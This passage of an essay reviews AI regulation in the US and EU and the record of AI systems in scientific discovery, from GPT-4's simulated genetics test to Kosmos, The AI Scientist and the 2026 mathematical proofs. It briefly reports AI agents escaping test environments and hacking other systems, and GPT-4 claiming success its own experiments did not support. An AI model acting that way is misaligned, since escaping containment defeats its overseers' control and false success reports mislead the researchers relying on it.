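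The American state laws are milder. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) sets out the main duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

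These laws do the most to reduce secrecy. Chatham House found in March 2026 that private companies still controlled most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails. SB 53 had been in force for only about three months by then, so the finding is weak evidence against it. A reporting duty still relies on the company to notice an incident and recognise it as serious. Independent audits would help. Illinois will require them every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

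European enforcement has barely begun. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web (October 2026). If they are right, the exemption would add to the enforcement gaps that Leslie and Perini describe.

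The case fits less well with the 2024 complaint about speculative dangers. Many readers in 2024 would have considered agents escaping from a test a speculative danger, but two years later it was a matter for regulators. The diagnosis of concentrated power still holds almost entirely, because the reporting duties and fines do not change who owns the chips and data centres.

### The case against heavier regulation

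Opponents of stricter rules argue that such rules slow useful work, and the Turing evidence includes many of their arguments. Researchers found in 2023 that no foundation model met the requirements of the EU's draft AI Act. If British and European rules differ, a company could have to pay for compliance twice. Checks also take up honest developers' time, while criminals ignore them. The losses are hard to see because nobody can identify a drug that a laboratory would have found with a model it never got.

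Compliance costs can strengthen the companies that Leslie wants to restrain. A $2 million audit, for example, would cost 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $10 million. The Turing evidence quotes Schrepel and Pentland's suspicion that large AI companies called for regulation early because it would keep smaller rivals out. New York's revenue threshold largely meets this objection by exempting the start-up, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

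In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) worry less about the amount of regulation than about its rigidity. They want rules that develop with the technology instead of disclosure requirements that legislators set once and leave alone. This would suit a field in which a model can be out of date within months, though companies would find it harder to plan for changing rules. Regulators would also need enough skilled staff to keep up, and Leslie and Perini say such regulators were already scarce.

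## Reception, and the test set by AI-made discoveries, 2023–2026

Leslie put his case on regulation to parliamentarians and summit visitors, but his essay on science drew little response. The Living Library, an online collection of writing on governance, reprinted its abstract, and no journal seems to have published a reply. The viewpoint he co-signed in *Nature Reviews Physics* in 2023 received more attention. Later articles in *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* cite it, though only in passing.

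Critics have not tested Leslie's argument in print, but they have argued at length about the same questions. Since 2024, AI systems have also produced results that he could not have known about when he wrote.

### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, ask why scientists find AI so attractive. They identify four roles that scientists imagine for it. An "Oracle" reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a "Surrogate" produces data in place of costly measurements or human volunteers, a "Quant" analyses datasets too large for people, and an "Arbiter" reviews papers. The appeal of each role is that AI could increase output and reduce human bias.

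Messeri and Crockett warn that people may come to think they understand the world better than they do. Suppose a model predicts with 97% accuracy which patients will fall ill. A doctor who uses it may believe she knows what causes the illness, although an accurate model can have little to do with the real causes. Whole fields can make similar mistakes. Researchers who mostly ask questions that suit AI may think they have explored every hypothesis when they have explored only a small share. They may also think a model is neutral, although it reflects the viewpoints of its developers and those in its training data. Messeri and Crockett compare such a field to a monoculture in farming, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. Social science provides a precedent, as online studies made questionnaires more common than observations of behaviour because questionnaires are easier to run online.

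The evidence for illusions of understanding is better for individuals than for scientific fields. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it more highly. In others, people who looked up explanations on the internet mistook access to information for their own knowledge. But the participants were not scientists at work, and the idea that science will become a monoculture is a forecast.

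Leslie's argument depends on a link between exaggerated ideas of AI and careless research, and Messeri and Crockett supply part of it. They report that people trust a source more when they think it understands the subject deeply, so talk of superhuman AI probably makes scientists less careful. They also report that people trust AI more for tasks that sound objective, which supports the objection that calling ChatGPT an instrument may increase trust in it. They add that better technology will not remove the illusion of understanding. This seems right, because a scientist can misunderstand a correct answer as easily as a false one.

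### Colleague or instrument?

In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), the four groups from the 2023 debate answer one another. They disagree most sharply about whether a language model is more like a colleague or a tool.

Schulz and colleagues think of generative AI as a knowledgeable research assistant. They see no need for new rules, because everyone knows that assistants make mistakes and checks their work, and authors already answer for what they publish. The group had GPT-4 write the first draft of their own contribution from meeting notes. They do worry about the companies that provide the models. While revising a paper, they found that they could no longer reproduce their first results, probably because the provider had changed the model. The group wants open models that laboratories can run themselves.

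Bender and colleagues reply that a junior researcher can take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it, whereas a tool just produces errors. They also object to machine-written literature reviews, in which the model writes a claim and then predicts a citation for it. They expected small, purpose-built models to do better at most scientific tasks. Marelli and colleagues also reject the comparison with an assistant, because a student can give her reasons when asked. They warn that checking the output may use up the time saved in writing it.

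Botvinick and Gershman want AI to remain a tool "no matter how intelligent" it becomes. They think a real colleague would be a person, with its own wishes about what to study, and that people should not grant AI that status. Schulz and colleagues answer that if a system had a record of choosing fruitful problems, scientists should accept its help.

Bender and colleagues argue largely from what language models cannot do, so a strong enough result could refute that part of their case. Botvinick and Gershman's case depends on a choice about who should run science, which no result could refute. Leslie's deflationary view combines both kinds of argument. AI-made discoveries can test his attack on the AGI bubble only so far as it is a judgement about capability, and they cannot test his defence of "democratic agency", which is a judgement about who should take part.

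### A simulated genetics laboratory

Ding and Li (2025), in *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, gave GPT-4 a simplified version of a discovery by the Nobel laureates François Jacob and Jacques Monod. In a simulated laboratory where bacteria make an enzyme when lactose is present, GPT-4 had to find out what three genes, P, I and O, do. The right answer was that I blocks the enzyme by a chemical signal, O blocks it physically and P does nothing.

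An experimenter could choose a cell with one chromosome (4 types) or two (4 × 4 = 16 types), and one of six amounts of lactose. This makes (4 + 16) × 6 = 120 possible experiments. GPT-4 designed its experiments, and one of the researchers ran them in the simulator and typed the results back. For comparison, Ding and Li used records of people who had done the same task for a 1997 study.

On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4 scored 1 and the human participants averaged 1.67. A second run the next day, 13 April 2024, also scored 1. GPT-4 generated five hypotheses, compared with an average of 14 for the participants, and planned all 12 of its experiments at once. In the textbook account of these bacteria, P helps to switch the enzyme on. GPT-4 kept to this account even though its own experiments did not support it, planned no further experiments and reported success.

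The title claims far more than two runs of one model can support. The human scores had a standard deviation of 1.00, so GPT-4 scored below average but well within the human range. The task also penalised knowledge of real biology, in which P does have a role. Still, GPT-4 kept to the literature even when its own data contradicted it, which gave laboratories in 2024 a good reason to heed Leslie's warning about unreflective overreliance. The experiment is obsolete as evidence about the models of late 2026.

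### Kosmos and The AI Scientist

Later systems worked for much longer without help. Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, starts from a dataset and a goal that a scientist supplies. Many copies of its agents then analyse the data or read papers in parallel, add their findings to a shared record and use that record to choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues report in *Kosmos* (2025) that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

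Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports. The checkers found 79.4% accurate overall, but the rate depended on the kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |

These percentages imply that only 19 statements were interpretations and 11 of them were right. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. If the true rate is close to 57.9% and errors are independent, an argument that needs three such statements would have all three right about one time in five (0.579³ ≈ 0.19). Interpretation is also the work that Leslie most wanted people to do together.

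In one run, Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in mice that researchers had put into a cold, torpor-like state. It reached the same main conclusion as a then-unpublished study by human researchers, that the cooled brain saves energy by recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out the alternative, that the brain was making new ones. The data could not support this step because they recorded amounts at one moment, not rates, as Mitchener and colleagues themselves point out. A biologist can trace such an error because Kosmos links every statement to a paper or to its code. This traceability is close to the auditability that Leslie asked of public offices in 2019.

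In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process of producing a paper in machine learning, a field whose experiments run on computers. Their system, The AI Scientist, proposes ideas, discards those too close to existing work, writes and runs the code, and drafts the manuscript. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which would probably have been enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

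That was a modest success, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

The team's automated reviewer deserves more attention than it got. It has the same balanced accuracy as human reviewers, 66%, but makes the opposite mistakes. The human reviewers in the comparison passed 17% of the papers that should have failed and failed 52% of those that should have passed. On papers from 2025, the automated reviewer passed 52% of the bad papers and failed 17% of the good ones. That would make it a very poor filter for a journal receiving large numbers of machine-written papers.

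### The proofs of 2026

Neither system solved a problem that had long stalled a whole field, and sceptics already had an explanation. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* argues that training makes a model more likely to repeat the prevailing view of a subject, whereas groundbreaking ideas challenge that view. On this account, apparent successes depend heavily on sampling many outputs and refining them repeatedly.

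Mathematical results from 2026 fit this badly. In May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and adds that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. In autumn, models settled much harder problems.

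On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. Imagine a network in which every point needs one of k colours. Each link carries a rule that pairs up the colours, so that the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, a computer finds it easily by trying each colour at one point and following the links. The difficulty begins when a few rules have to be broken. For any small numbers ε and δ, the conjecture states, there is a k for which the following two cases are NP-hard to tell apart:

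- some colouring obeys at least a share 1 − ε of the rules
- no colouring obeys more than a share δ of them

Even when ε and δ are both 1%, so that the choice is between 99% and 1%, the problem is still hard. "NP-hard" means that a fast general method for this problem would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. As a result, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation technique is also NP-hard for many optimisation problems.

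Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports the reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She said it invents a completely new construction. She also found much of it unclear, and wrote that it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

The Erdős counterexample and the Unique Games proof are strong evidence against the view that language models can only rearrange what people have written. According to Quanta Magazine, the model applied ideas from a distant branch of mathematics to Erdős's question about points in a plane. The systems may well have tried many ideas first, as mathematicians do, but the failed attempts don't make the successful one less new. Quanta also reports that, in another case, an AI system found an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible, which a model that could only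 repeat the prevailing view would not have done.

### Why a proof checker does not settle laboratory science

Lean, a proof-checking program, has certified the Unique Games proof. Someone writes the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule. Readers then don't have to trust the author, human or machine. They only have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, which is far less work than reading the proof.

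Checking a proof in Lean does not show why it works. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that, apparently, almost none of OpenAI's new proofs had yet been understood by any human. This is an unusually clear case of Messeri and Crockett's worry, since mathematicians can now be certain that a theorem is true without understanding why. Lean also catches errors only in the results that are run through it, and some of OpenAI's were not. The company withdrew three papers the next day and patched 14 over a sign error, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026).

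Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, because a program can check that a conclusion follows from a set of equations but not that the equations describe a living cell. To check that, somebody has to grow the cells, measure them and rule out contamination. The delay matters for discovery as well as for trust, since a system working on a theorem can test thousands of attempts against a checker in a day, while one attempt at a drug may take weeks and a lot of money.

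*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes several laboratory results from AI systems. Google's Co-Scientist suggested repurposing existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them worked on cells in the laboratory. It also proposed a mechanism by which genetic elements move between bacteria, which a human-led project confirmed independently. Robin, another multi-agent system, proposed two candidate treatments for a common form of blindness, with encouraging results outside the body. These are early successes, because many compounds that work in a dish fail in patients. A candidate for a rare inherited bowel disease, which the company Recursion's platform helped to identify, has reached early clinical trials, though robots, large datasets and human partners all contributed to it.

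Leslie wanted machines to suggest where to look, and people to design the tests and build the theories. Most of this laboratory work is still divided that way, although robotic laboratories are taking over some of the testing. The division no longer holds in the mathematics, where the model supplied both the idea and its justification.

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (June 2026), Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion to Leslie's and want institutions to govern AI "as an epistemic actor rather than a mere instrument". Their practical demands would not surprise him. They want limits on what an agent may do, audit trails and human checkpoints where agents run physical experiments, and they leave responsibility with people. They also leave the creation of new conceptual frames to people, while AI works through possibilities already latent in existing knowledge.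 Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof, four months after their paper, makes this division look doubtful, at least in mathematics.

### Pressure on the norms of research

The proofs also bear on Leslie's claim that generative AI puts the norms of good research under pressure. On 11 September 2026 Dor Minzer, a mathematician at MIT, heard a rumour that OpenAI was about to announce a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. He and two doctoral students had proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, and were still writing it up. Three days later they posted a 95-page paper. According to Huxiu, a note on the first page said that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not yet what they wanted. They had done nothing improper, but fear of losing credit made them publish before the paper was ready for readers.

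Jimenez and colleagues report a different strain on journals, where AI-written manuscripts arrive faster than people can review them. They also report that invented citations have become so common that a leading preprint server has publicised sanctions. These citations directly support Leslie's fear of overreliance, because an author who had looked up the references would have found the error. Lu and colleagues decided in advance to withdraw their workshop papers because they did not want to set a precedent for fully automated research before scientists had agreed how to disclose and judge it.

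Minzer's haste fits the symptom Leslie described better than the cause he gave. Leslie feared that scientists would rely too much on systems they overrated, whereas Minzer hurried because a system might already have solved the problem, which it had. That pressure would remain even if everyone had a realistic view of AI. According to Huxiu, AGMAI, a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI, has called for openness about how such results are produced and for funding to check them. These remedies are closer to Leslie's thinking because they help outsiders question a result.

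The pressure may fall hardest on young researchers. A company can now solve a doctoral student's problem before she does, and Huxiu predicts that this will narrow the choice of topics. The prediction matters to Leslie's argument because young mathematicians learn to judge proofs by working for years on their own. If many of them turn away from hard problems, fewer people will be able to question machine-produced proofs.
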